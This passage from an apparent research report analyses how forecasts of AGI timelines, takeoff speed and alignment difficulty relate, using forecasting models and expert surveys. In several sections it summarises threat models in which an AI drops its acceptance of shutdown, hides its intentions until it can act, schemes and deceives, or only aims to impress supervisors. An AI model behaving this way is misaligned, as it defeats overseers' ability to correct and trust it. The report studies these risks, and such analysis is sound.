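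A forecaster who finds both routes plausible could expect early AGI to develop from language models over several years, and late AGI to come from a new paradigm and take off almost at once. Like Altman's argument, this links later AGI with faster takeoff, but for a different reason.

Recent events favour Forethought's first premise. Altman said in an interview that models OpenAI uses internally are already speeding up its research, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. These events don't settle whether software alone can sustain a takeoff, a question that simulations of AI progress address more directly.

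Byrnes's premises have held up less well. He predicted that language models would remain research tools comparable to code editors and would not become autonomous researchers. His example of a problem that can stay unsolved for a long time despite a large reward was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. "Research tool" is now a poor description of language models, although proving theorems is very different from founding and running a billion-dollar company, which Byrnes thinks they will never do unaided.

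### How holding difficulty fixed reverses the sign

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* uses a definition of takeoff speed from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and sudden otherwise. The definition is about economic growth, but the same reasoning applies to AI capability.

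If AGI is equally difficult to build in both cases, it arrives sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before AGI. It speeds up AI research, attracts investment and takes over jobs, which frees more people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, the earlier systems do little, so researchers have to do the same work without much help.

The original title left out that condition, and a reader persuaded the writer to add it. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard will expect a gradual takeoff and a long wait. Someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest capabilities will expect a sudden takeoff soon. The table shows the effect with invented figures. Each cell gives an average AGI arrival date and the probability of that combination.

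| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 2028 (10%) | 2030 (40%) |
| AGI is hard to build | 2038 (40%) | 2040 (10%) |
| Difficulty unknown | 2036 | 2032 |

In each of the first two rows, AGI arrives two years earlier when takeoff is gradual than when it is sudden. In the bottom row it arrives four years later, because most gradual takeoffs happen where AGI is hard to build and most sudden ones happen where it is easy. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Two survey respondents who agree on every number in the table could still give opposite answers if only one of them assumes the difficulty is known. Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, so a joint forecast of timelines and takeoff should use the bottom row.

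Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the comparison within rows. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* presents a slow takeoff as one where AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky replies that the date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect that date to be later. This puts the two sides in different rows of the table, so a comparison within one row doesn't describe their disagreement.

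The meaning of "equally difficult" is also unclear. One reader of the forum post proposed fixing the date of an AI half as hard to build as AGI. Suppose that date is ten years away, and that in a sudden takeoff AGI follows at once. In a gradual takeoff, AGI would arrive in 15 years, or perhaps 12.5 if useful AI speeds up the work. AGI then arrives later in a gradual takeoff, even though difficulty is still fixed in a sense.

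### Less time to correct mistakes

The simplest argument linking takeoff to alignment is that a fast takeoff leaves less time to find and fix problems. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out Altman's view, calls a slower takeoff "easier to make safe". Forethought gives a more specific reason: the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones and to help with alignment research. These methods work less well if each model is far more capable than the last, and a fast takeoff also gives people and institutions less time to react.

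This argument is about whether developers finish the work of alignment, not how much work there is. In the catastrophe example from the start of the report, it would help explain why risk rises to 60% when takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, but it would give no reason to change the probability that the two occur together. A respondent who accepts only this argument can consistently answer 50% to the median question about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty and still fear a fast takeoff. An analyst who uses it to raise both the risk estimate and the correlation between fast takeoff and hard alignment counts it twice.

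The main objection is that AI could speed up alignment research as well. Suppose a takeoff requires five years of capability research at today's pace, and AI makes that research ten times as fast, so that takeoff lasts six months. If alignment research also goes ten times as fast, developers still get five years' worth of it. If it goes only three times as fast, they get a year and a half's worth. The amount of alignment research done during takeoff therefore depends on the ratio between the two speeds, though a shorter takeoff still leaves less time for lawmaking and other slow human processes.

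OpenAI's essay described a plan to use AI first to help people evaluate complex models, and later to come up with new alignment techniques. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists the premises such a plan needs: checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, the research requires only narrow AI, and progress is continuous enough for each model to help align the next.

Byrnes doubts that using AI for alignment research would work if the AI came from a new paradigm. By the time such systems could contribute, inventing superintelligence would be far easier for them. An AI that isn't yet aligned might also aim only to impress its supervisors, and people have often found mistaken alignment ideas impressive.

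AI's research successes in 2026 make it much more plausible that AI can supply the labour for alignment research. They are weaker evidence that people can check the results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable test exists for a claim that a superintelligence will behave well.

### One cause of fast takeoff and hard alignment

A separate argument implies that alignment itself is harder if takeoff is fast. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), MIRI president Soares expects that some AI system will eventually become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He predicts that "in the same stroke" its alignment will prove shallow and fail to carry over to the new situations.

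Soares argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about accurate reasoning, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, but that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those of its developers. A model that learned to accept shutdown in training may therefore lose that habit once it understands that staying switched on would help it achieve almost any other goal. The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did so by giving them an appetite for food and sex. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

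Yudkowsky describes a threshold with a similar effect. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has reason to wait and behave well, while one certain of hiding everything has reason to act. A small gain in ability could suddenly change what AI does to the world and show that its earlier good behaviour was no evidence of alignment.

Byrnes states the common cause most clearly. He expects the new paradigm to make AI far more capable for a given amount of computing power and, at the same time, far harder to align, with a stronger tendency to scheme and deceive. The paradigm plays the same role as the discovery K in the earlier Bayesian network, which raised the chances of both fast takeoff and hard alignment though neither affected the other. Under this argument, someone who learns that takeoff is fast should expect alignment to be harder. But a law that slowed takeoff would only give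 people longer to work on alignment, without making it any easier.

The argument can hold even if alignment isn't near the impossible end of Olah's spectrum. Soares calls it "flatly false" that he thinks the problem is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and compares it to mastering an ordinary scientific field. He accepts that it is trickier because people probably have to solve it before they have much experience with general intelligence, but that alone wouldn't make him pessimistic. He is pessimistic because hardly anyone is working on the hardest parts. Survey researchers who inferred his view of alignment difficulty from his view of the risk would therefore be mistaken.

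The evidence from evolution for the common cause is a single case, and Soares grants that developers, unlike natural selection, can see the problem coming and adjust the training. Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision AI will have. A respondent who expects close supervision throughout takeoff has less reason to accept the link.

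People can also assume the common cause without defending it. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* considered two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. In the second, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and the chance of survival is 50% if companies speed up and 5% if they don't. If the two worlds are equally likely, speeding up gives a 25% chance of survival and not speeding up gives 3%. The reader left out worlds with a slow takeoff and hard alignment, or a fast takeoff and easy alignment, and so assumed that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are perfectly correlated.

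### Replies from those who expect gradual progress

In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier (2025) argues that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier answers that if progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, developers get more than one try, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. She also reports that Yudkowsky denies relying on a fast takeoff.

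In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) defends the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's takeover story, AIs can't improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity, and Harms takes this as a sign that the argument works without a rapid intelligence explosion. Harms agrees that gradual progress would help by letting people practise on weaker systems. But Harms argues that people would still get only one try at the first system able to take over the world, just as earlier space missions would not give them a second chance to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

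Both sides could be describing coherent joint beliefs. Someone who agrees with Collier might put the chance of hard alignment at 80% if takeoff is fast and 30% if it is slow. Someone who agrees with Harms might say 98% and 95%. The second hypothetical respondent is more pessimistic but sees a much weaker link between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, because takeoff speed can hardly change a probability that is already close to 1. The people most worried about AI therefore may not be the ones who see the strongest dependence.

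Another reply is that a new paradigm may come but would not cause a sharp takeoff. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argues that a weak version of the new paradigm would come first, that developers would combine it with language models, and that it would run on huge clusters long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. AI took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The reader estimates that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If this is right, a new paradigm could still make alignment harder but would not make takeoff much faster, and most of the correlation would disappear.

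Over the past two years, language models have improved through many generations, each with obvious predecessors. This is evidence that progress has been gradual so far, but it can't rule out a later jump. Yudkowsky points out that a sudden change in what a technology can do often looks continuous to anyone who searches the technology's history for precursors.

### Timelines and alignment

Short timelines leave less time to prepare. Forethought notes that if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gains 8 or 18 years of progress in relevant fields such as mathematics, philosophy and cybersecurity. It also estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years.

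MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, and human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. Like the argument about fast takeoffs, this argument is about how much alignment work people will have finished before such an AI is built. It leaves open whether an AI built in 2028 would be inherently harder to align than one built in 2045.

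On that narrower question, Forethought thinks an early AI might be easier to align, because the current paradigm may be "unusually safe". Today's models come to understand human values by learning from human writing, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system that learned only by winning games such as StarCraft would lack that understanding, and a few years before ChatGPT, many researchers expected AGI to come from systems of that kind. The sooner superintelligence arrives, the more likely it is to descend from today's language models, and the more of today's alignment research will apply to it. Byrnes is more pessimistic but also concludes that earlier AI would be easier to align, because he expects language models to be replaced by a new paradigm that would be much harder to align.

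The premise that language models are easy to align has some support. Collier observes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025 and that openly hostile behaviour was extremely rare. But she doubts that the methods behind this will work on much more capable and autonomous systems. Soares had said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy, because he expects models to give them before their abilities increase sharply. Widespread use is therefore much weaker evidence about a superintelligence built from current models than about the models themselves.

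Forethought still concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines, because it gives more weight to extra preparation and a slower takeoff than to the safety of the current paradigm. Someone could agree with this and still think that alignment itself is easier if AI comes early.

These arguments can also conflict when someone accepts all of them. Suppose Forethought persuades a respondent to give an 80% chance that takeoff is faster than their median estimate if AGI comes early. Soares persuades them to give an 80% chance that alignment is harder than their median estimate if takeoff is fast. They also find the current paradigm unusually safe, so they give only a 40% chance that alignment is harder than their median estimate if AGI comes early. Given the first two answers, the consistency rule for median answers requires the third to be at least 60%. If they lowered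 the first two answers to 65%, the minimum would fall to 30% and all three answers would be consistent. Otherwise they have to give up part of at least one argument.

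## What quantitative models of AI progress imply

Each run of a simulation is one complete future, with a single date for automated coding and a single takeoff duration, so thousands of runs together make a valid joint distribution. This avoids the contradictory answers that someone can reach when persuaded by several arguments at once. Simulations also estimate the size of relationships for which verbal arguments give only a direction. However, the people who build simulations don't always believe the results, and one developer of the most detailed current model doubts the link it produces between timelines and takeoff.

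### How shared inputs create dependence

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the result and repeats the process. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website that summarises 10,000 such runs of a 2023 takeoff model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy.

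Suppose, using invented figures, that AI needs 4 or 8 units of progress to automate coding, then 2 or 4 more to reach superintelligence, and that it progresses at 1 or 2 units a year. Each value has a 50% chance, and the modeller draws the three inputs independently, so there are eight equally likely futures.

| Coding automated in | Share of futures | Chance that takeoff lasts only one year |
|---|---|---|
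| 2 years | 25% | 50% |
| 4 years | 50% | 25% |
| 8 years | 25% | 0% |
| Any time | 100% | 25% |

Early automation goes with a fast takeoff here although the modeller never put in a correlation. The link comes from speed, which affects both outputs. Each distance affects only one output and so weakens the link. On a logarithmic scale, the Pearson correlation between arrival time and takeoff duration is

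V / √((V + V₁)(V + V₂)),

where V is the variance of the logarithm of speed, and V₁ and V₂ are the same for the two distances. All three are equal in the example, so the correlation is 0.5. If the first distance varied by a factor of four instead of two, V₁ would be four times as large and the correlation would fall to 0.32. Greater uncertainty about the date alone makes the date less informative about takeoff.

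### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same equations before and after coding is automated, so researchers can study timelines and takeoff together.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecast for this stage starts from time horizons, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder needs and extend the trend until it reaches that horizon. They track progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The trend could slow if companies run short of chips, money or energy. It could also accelerate, either because AI speeds up AI research or because each doubling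 of the horizon is easier than the last. The forecasters think the horizon must eventually become infinite, since some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers in research taste. Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage's length depends on how good the Automated Coder's taste already is, how quickly taste improves, and how much automated coding helps when a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments.

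In the third stage, which leads to superintelligence, AI with better taste builds AI with still better taste, while new ideas become harder to find. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's boost to research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. Otherwise the acceleration may not last, delaying superintelligence until more computing power is available.

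Let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months when b is 0.7 and six and a half years when b is 1.2. These calculations leave out growth in computing power and any limits to intelligence. With Lifland's inputs, b is 1.2 in the median case, but it is below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. The whole takeoff, from Automated Coder to superintelligence, lasts less than a year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%.

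Several inputs affect both the date and the takeoff.

| Input | Effect on the Automated Coder's date | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| How much automation speeds up research | Direct | Direct |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Direct | Direct |
| Growth in computing power | Direct | Direct |
| How quickly coding ability improves | Direct | Through a correlation with research taste |
| How quickly research taste improves | Small | Large |
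| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Large | No direct effect |

### How strong the link is

In the December 2025 results, 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 have a b below 0.7, compared with 17% of all runs. (A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder.) The forecasters attribute the difference to some inputs that make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder milestone, and to their choice to correlate the inputs for coding ability with those for research taste.

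By Bayes' rule, a run with such a low b is about 2.6 times as likely as any other run to reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This link is fairly modest on the scales used for elicitation. If the 2027 runs are roughly the earliest tenth, a Pearson correlation of only about 0.3 in the normal copula is enough to turn 17% into 35%. A respondent whose beliefs had that correlation would give about a 60% chance that takeoff is faster than their median estimate if coding is automated earlier than their median date.

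That conversion treats b as a stand-in for takeoff speed. Two runs with the same b can have takeoffs of different lengths, because computing power also grows during takeoff. Timelines could be more strongly linked to takeoff duration than to b. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that growth in computing power and research staff will slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI hasn't arrived. A late takeoff would then have less new hardware to draw on.

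The interview also shows why subtracting one published median from another is a poor way to estimate takeoff duration. Lifland's medians at the time were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails, so some futures with an early Automated Coder still have a very slow takeoff, which pushes back the median for the later milestone. Very fast takeoffs can't offset these, because no takeoff can last less than zero years.

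If a later Automated Coder always meant a longer takeoff, the medians would add up exactly, and the second would fall in 2033. The mismatch therefore implies that the link between the coder's arrival date and the length of takeoff is less than perfect, though Lifland's figures can't show whether it is weak or strong.

### What changed in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because they shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

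Surveys of Anthropic's employees support the same conclusion. According to the AI Futures Project, the coding speed-up that employees reported from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate the speed-up, but this bias would explain the rise only if it had grown significantly.

The same evidence about timelines can have different implications for takeoff, depending on which model input it changes. If horizons are growing faster because AI research is easier than expected, takeoff should probably be faster too. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had rapidly increased their use of reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so at the same pace. A temporary boost like that would be much weaker evidence of a faster takeoff.

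In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters also began to account for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can have any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Overall, timelines became slightly shorter and the model's takeoffs became slower. These two revisions had different causes, so they don't imply that the forecasters think early AI goes with a slow takeoff.

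### A simpler model with eight inputs

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, tests how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity matters. Its model has 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa objects in particular to the AI Futures Model's input for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that input can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Because time horizons matter directly only up to the Automated Coder, this uncertainty is mostly about the arrival date. It weakens the link between that date and takeoff in the same way as the more variable distance in the earlier example.

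Kwa leaves out time horizons altogether. The share of AI research that AI can automate, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v).

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount needed to automate half of the research, and v sets how quickly automation responds to better AI. Automation frees people to work on the remaining tasks, so E grows faster and f increases again. Kwa deliberately makes cautious assumptions, for example that AI never automates everything and that time horizon growth doesn't accelerate on its own. The median run still passes 99% automation in 2032.

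The timeline forecast thus holds even when the model is drastically simplified. But the note can't be used to confirm the link between timelines and takeoff, because Kwa omits research taste, which drives the fastest takeoffs in the larger model, and presents the results only as timeline forecasts.

The equation does produce a similar link within the period it covers. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute must grow by a factor of about e^(4.6/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so this factor ranges from about 1,000 to about 240 million. A higher 1/v delays 99% automation and lengthens the transition from 50%, so late automation would tend to be gradual even though Kwa drew the underlying inputs independently.

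### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%. He then used a simulation to estimate how quickly spending, better chips, better software and AI's own research would close that gap.

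Davidson found that the link between AGI timelines and takeoff speed reverses when the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, as in the earlier table. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. The full report, published by Open Philanthropy, gives two reasons for the faster takeoff. First, the gap between the two milestones can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so an easy AGI rules out a large gap. Second, if AGI is easy, the largest training run will use only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, which leaves developers room to scale up quickly. With difficulty held fixed, however, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years, because AI capable of speeding up research arrived later.

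Conditional on AGI by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% probability to a takeoff of less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. These probabilities are averaged over more than seventy possible arrival years, so they don't give the chance of a fast takeoff if AGI arrives in 2028. The nearest substitute is a version of the forecast in which AGI needs 100,000 times less computing power, which raises the probability of a takeoff under a year to 40% and under three years to 70%. But this version conditions on how difficult AGI is to develop, and a given arrival date is compatible with many levels of difficulty.

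The model's dates are now largely outdated. Its median for AGI was 2043, but the AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The missing variable

None of these simulations includes alignment difficulty. Davidson says the framework can't predict whether an unaligned AI would kill everyone. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, which excludes any pause to work on alignment.

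Both groups discuss how alignment could affect timelines and takeoff speed. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, thinks poor alignment could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder, because technical skill is less useful in a system people can't rely on. Hard alignment would then tend to go with later automation. Davidson expects a successfully aligned AGI to take about ten years to spread through the economy, held back by regulation, caution and the usual delays. Misaligned AI could have a sudden effect once it was able to disempower people and tried to do so. This links alignment to how fast AI affects the world, not to how fast its capabilities improve.

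The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project covers more of these questions. In a 2022 summary report, Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues mapped the main disagreements about AI risk as a network connecting routes to human-level AI, takeoff, the goals that trained systems acquire, safety research and ways of losing control. Their software could hold probabilities for these questions, but the report mainly described how the questions are connected and did not give a joint forecast of timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty.

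Scenario writers have to choose a combination of timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty by hand. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a few months' delay is enough to align AI. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending in which alignment takes much longer, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. Such a scenario describes one point in a joint distribution but doesn't show how likely nearby points are.

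Adding alignment difficulty to a simulation as another independent input wouldn't help. If it affected nothing else in the model, its correlation with takeoff speed would be zero by construction, and readers could easily mistake that zero for a finding.

### Whose belief is a simulated correlation?

A simulated correlation follows from the model's equations and the joint distribution of its inputs, so an author who accepts both must also accept the correlation, even if it is surprising. But modellers often draw inputs independently because it is simpler, and the correlation then partly reflects that choice.

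A model's author can check whether two inputs are independent by asking whether learning the value of one would change their mind about the other. In the example with two distances and a speed, someone might think that a long distance to automated coding suggests a long distance from there to superintelligence. If the logarithms of the two distances had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between arrival time and takeoff duration would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If the logarithms had a correlation of −1, arrival time and takeoff duration would be uncorrelated.

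The AI Futures forecasters deliberately correlated some of their inputs, so those correlations reflect their judgement. It is harder to tell where the model's overall link between short timelines and fast takeoffs comes from. Kokotajlo wrote of this link, "I'm not sure that's correct". He suspects that a late AGI could bring an extremely fast takeoff, partly because of the compute overhang that Altman described and partly because the first methods to work would be so inefficient that they could be improved a lot. The model doesn't capture this.

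Lifland adjusted the December results by moving the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Lifland separately raised the chance of a takeoff under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. These adjustments change the two marginals but leave the joint belief open, because they don't specify whether the extra fast takeoffs belong with early or late dates for the Automated Coder.

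Halstead's method in August kept arrival dates and takeoff speeds linked. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident, reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, and reweighted the model's runs to match. In a simplified version with three periods, each run in which the Automated Coder arrives before 2030 would count for 60/70, or 0.86, of its original weight, and each run in which it arrives after 2035 would count for about twice as much as before. This keeps the model's takeoff forecast for each arrival period but changes the overall takeoff forecast, because late runs count for more. Halstead also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the runs. Since the caps don't depend on the arrival date, they probably weaken the link by shortening the slow takeoffs that tend to follow late arrivals.

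A forecaster who is unsure about the AI Futures Model can also average it with a rival view. Suppose they give two-thirds weight to the model, on which the answer to the median question is roughly 60%, and one-third to an overhang view, on which it is 30%. The weights and the 30% are invented. If both views have the same marginals, the combined answer is about 50%, and the link between early AI and fast takeoff disappears.

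## What surveys of AI experts have asked and what their answers can show

Simulated correlations may not match anyone's beliefs, so the more direct approach is to ask people. Surveys have asked AI researchers about timelines, takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, but in separate questions. An analyst can use the answers to check whether respondents who expect AI to arrive early also tend to expect a fast takeoff, but not whether any respondent thinks a fast takeoff is more likely if AI arrives early.

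The largest survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts about their views on AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. In a 2021 survey that is now mainly of historical interest, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people working on long-term AI risk about two causes of existential catastrophe: too little technical safety research, and AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intend.

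| Survey | Respondents | Timelines | Takeoff | Alignment difficulty | Same person answered on all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | No question | No question | Only the risk of catastrophe | No |
| Expert Survey, October 2023 | 2,778 | Date of human-level AI | Chance of rapid change after human-level AI | Difficulty compared with other AI problems | Roughly 250 people, by chance |
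| Field, 2025 | 111 | Whether AGI is too far away to worry about | No question | Related beliefs, such as whether people can switch AI off | No |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Year by which AGI is 50% likely | No question | Only the risk of extinction or disempowerment | No |

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still lists those results as "coming soon".

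The main timeline question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group answered similar questions about the full automation of all occupations, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts.

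These forecasts are now badly out of date. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI has already solved several such problems. The survey is still useful because the same people also answered questions about what would happen after HLMI.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of three takeoff questions, of which each person saw at most one:

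- 299 people judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance".
- 298 people estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress, for example tenfold. The medians were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.
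- 282 people estimated the chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions. The medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

The last question comes closest to measuring takeoff duration. It gives two points on each respondent's distribution: the probability that going from HLMI to something like superintelligence takes less than two years, and the probability that it takes less than thirty. But respondents were asked to assume only that HLMI would exist "at some point", so their answers are marginal forecasts of takeoff, averaged over all the HLMI arrival dates they consider possible.

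For alignment, respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a highly capable system may pursue exactly the objective its makers specified, at the expense of things they care about but left out. Of the 1,274 people who then compared this problem's difficulty with that of other problems in AI, 57% rated it harder or much harder, 30% as hard, and 13% easier.

This relative rating is hard to combine with a date. Someone who expects HLMI in 2100 because everything in AI is difficult might call alignment "as hard" as other problems. Someone who expects HLMI in 2030 might call it "much harder" than problems that are being solved quickly, and still think it needs less work than the first person does. The rating could therefore make early dates appear to go with hard alignment even if respondents who expect HLMI sooner don't think alignment needs more work.

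Changes between surveys provide weak evidence about whether researchers link timelines to takeoff speed. From 2022 to 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the median answers about takeoff stayed the same. If researchers thought early AI strongly implied a fast takeoff, one might expect both to move. But a modest link would be easy to miss. Suppose the news of 2023 moved a typical respondent's HLMI date earlier by a third of a standard deviation, the correlation between early HLMI and fast takeoff in that person's beliefs was 0.3, and the news affected takeoff only through the date. The respondent's probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI would then rise from 10% to about 12%, and most people would still write 10%.

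### How many people answered on all three

AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Each person sees only one of the two ways of asking about dates, but the selection in one part of the survey is otherwise independent of the selection in another, so the overlaps can be estimated from the response rates. About 62% of respondents gave a usable HLMI date, so about 174 of the 282 people who answered the superintelligence question should have given one too. About 46% of respondents rated the difficulty of alignment, so about 80 people should have given all three answers.

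| Answers from the same person | Expected number of people | Correlations too small to distinguish from zero |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI date and alignment difficulty | 786 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| HLMI date and superintelligence within two years | 174 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Superintelligence within two years and alignment difficulty | 129 | −0.17 to 0.17 |
| All three | 80 | −0.22 to 0.22 for each pair |

An analyst could enlarge the sample by using all three takeoff questions and ranking each person against others who saw the same one. About 540 people would then have both a date and a takeoff answer, and about 250 of them would also have an alignment answer. But the ranks would mix three different ideas of takeoff, and one of the questions asks for an opinion about an argument.

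### Whether experts fall into two camps

Field's respondents were mostly academics, with smaller numbers from industry and AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that their answers tended to cluster into two views. People with the "controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

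These correlations between statements don't show that the experts divide into two camps. The same statements would correlate if the experts all lay on a single spectrum from unworried to very worried, with most near the middle. Some also overlap in meaning, such as the statements that people overstate catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. Field's diagram of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, which with 111 people has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.42.

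The survey covers timelines only indirectly. Field asked when people *should* build AGI, and those who wanted it sooner were more confident that they could turn off a misbehaving AI. This links a preference to a belief about control. Preferences are a poor substitute for forecasts, since someone might want to slow down because they expect short timelines, fast takeoff or hard alignment. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey with the same problem, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

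Field's closest question to a forecast asked whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed that it is. Answers to this depend on both when people expect AGI and how much preparation they think it needs. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could disagree because they think alignment will take 30 years, so their answer would already partly reflect their view of alignment difficulty.

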